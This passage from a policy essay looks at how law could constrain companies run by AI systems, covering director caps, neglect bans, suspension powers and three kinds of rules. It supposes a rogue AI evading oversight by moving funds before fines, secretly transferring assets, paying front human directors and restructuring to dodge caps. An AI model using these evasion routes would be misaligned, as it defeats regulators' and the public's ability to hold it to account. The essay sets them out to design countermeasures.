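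An AI-run company could also avoid banks. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push rogue agents to cryptocurrencies, which lack identity checks and a way to reverse payments. They suggest that developers train models to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human authorises them, though someone with a downloadable model could train the refusal out. Cryptocurrency is still less useful to the company than money in a bank, because it has to pay rent and taxes, and landlords and governments mostly want ordinary money.

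American states face a further limit because they may not obstruct interstate commerce. Ohio could require a Delaware company to register before opening a shop in Ohio, but it would struggle to stop the company from shipping pans to customers there.

### Punishing the company

A fine can take only what the company holds, and an AI that expects one may move the money first. It could also sell the stock and the brand to a second company, and LoPucki notes that such a sale may leave no public record. A court can undo a transfer meant to cheat creditors, but only if it finds the transfer. Freezing the accounts before announcing the fine would work better, provided the bank obeys the court.

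In the United States, a state's courts cannot dissolve a company that another state created, so Ohio could expel a Delaware company but not dissolve it. Under the Delaware trial, officials could suspend an AI company at once and then ask the state's Court of Chancery to dissolve it. Suspension is more useful than dissolution in an emergency because the company stops trading while the court considers the case.

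These weaknesses make the required human officeholder more important. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, and that all of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. She argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and lorries, which require registration and proof of funds and allow suspension.

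### One human, a thousand companies

An AI that needs human directors for its companies could hire the same person for many of them. Britain sets no legal limit on how many directorships one person can hold. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said that the largest number of active appointments linked to one individual was 1,008. The true figure could be higher, because a person may appear under several names until identity checks are complete.

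Some countries cap the number of companies one person can direct. India generally allows 20, not counting dormant companies, and Ireland allows 25, with exceptions. A director working 2,000 hours a year could give 100 hours to each of 20 companies, but only about two hours to each of 1,008. Under a cap of 20, an AI running 4,000 companies would need 200 directors, any of whom might ask questions or talk to the police.

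A cap on directorships would need exceptions. Company Record's *The UK's Missing Director Cap* finds that people with mass directorships include finance directors of large groups who sit on the boards of dozens of dormant subsidiaries. A cap that counted each group of companies once would not affect them, but an AI could then avoid the cap by arranging its companies as a group.

A duty to pay attention may do more than a cap, and Britain already punishes directors who neglect it. *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, from the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates failed companies, describes how a firm called Atherton paid a man named Taylor to become sole director of companies that had stopped trading. He made inadequate attempts to find their assets or learn what business they had done. The agency's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties*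 describes another director linked to the scheme, Suzanne Harley-Davies, who said she had no part in creating or running it. The agency banned her because her neglect had let it continue.

This approach suits AI-run companies because officials only have to prove that the director was not doing the job, not that an AI was in charge. A legislature could also presume neglect when a person directs more than, say, 20 trading companies, unless the director proves otherwise. But a ban from directorships would do little to deter someone who earned a small fee for a signature, so the director would also need to be liable for some of the harm.

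The director must also be someone the authorities can reach. According to Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show* (2025), about 900,000 British companies have only foreign directors, who are "in practice untouchable". It also found that these companies are 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud. This is a correlation, but it supports requiring at least one accountable resident, as the stricter Argentine bill would.

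Officials can also pursue the firms that set up front companies. Stevens & Bolton's *The great British strike off targeting fraudsters* describes a company that had registered between 4,000 and 5,000 businesses at one London address. An investigation closed three company-service providers and barred key individuals from registering more companies. To set up thousands of companies quickly, an AI will probably need such a provider, unless it files the forms itself.

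### Label, role or activity

Legislators could write a limit as a label rule ("no AI persons"), a role rule ("a human must decide") or an activity rule ("no political spending if an AI directs it").

| Rule | What officials must prove | Cheapest way round it | Reach over outside companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | The owner or claimant is itself an AI | Act through a company | Small, since the outsider is a company |
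| Role | The named human did not really decide | Hire a human who approves everything | Small, since the home state's law governs management |
| Activity | An AI directed a particular act | Have a human adopt the AI's choice, or spend a dividend personally | Good, if the act happens in the host state |

The label rule is the easiest to prove because hardly anyone needs to break it. It keeps AIs from owning property that no human can take back, which may matter more in fifty years than now.

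The role rule addresses the right problem, but it requires officials to judge thousands of decisions. If the founder rejects one proposal in 500 and reads about a tenth of the rest, a judge would have no obvious point at which the founder stopped running the company. The rule works better as a licence condition, because the host state can then enforce it and revoke the licence. A list of the few decisions that a human must make, such as closing a warehouse or taking on large debts, would also help.

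An activity rule lets investigators focus on a single payment. They can ask for the messages from the week before the kitchenware company bought $400,000 of advertisements, without examining the rest of its business. A sworn certificate like the one Minnesota required would make their task easier if the director who signed it also had to explain the choice of candidate. An AI could draft a convincing explanation in seconds, but it could not answer questions for the director in an interview. If the AI had chosen the candidate, a founder could truthfully claim to own the company but would be lying if they swore that the choice was their own.

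If a rule bars an AI-run company from political spending, its owner can still take a dividend and spend it personally as the AI advises. A law that forbade this would restrict a citizen's own speech. Where personal political spending has no limit, as with independent expenditures in the United States, the rule mainly restrains entities without owners and owners who do not want their names on the advertisements.

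Rules that apply whether people or AIs run a company are the easiest to enforce, because officials do not have to read approval logs to find out who makes its decisions. Examples are compulsory insurance and Hawaii's law, which will restrict companies' election spending. But these rules also bind ordinary businesses, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is challenging Hawaii's law in court.
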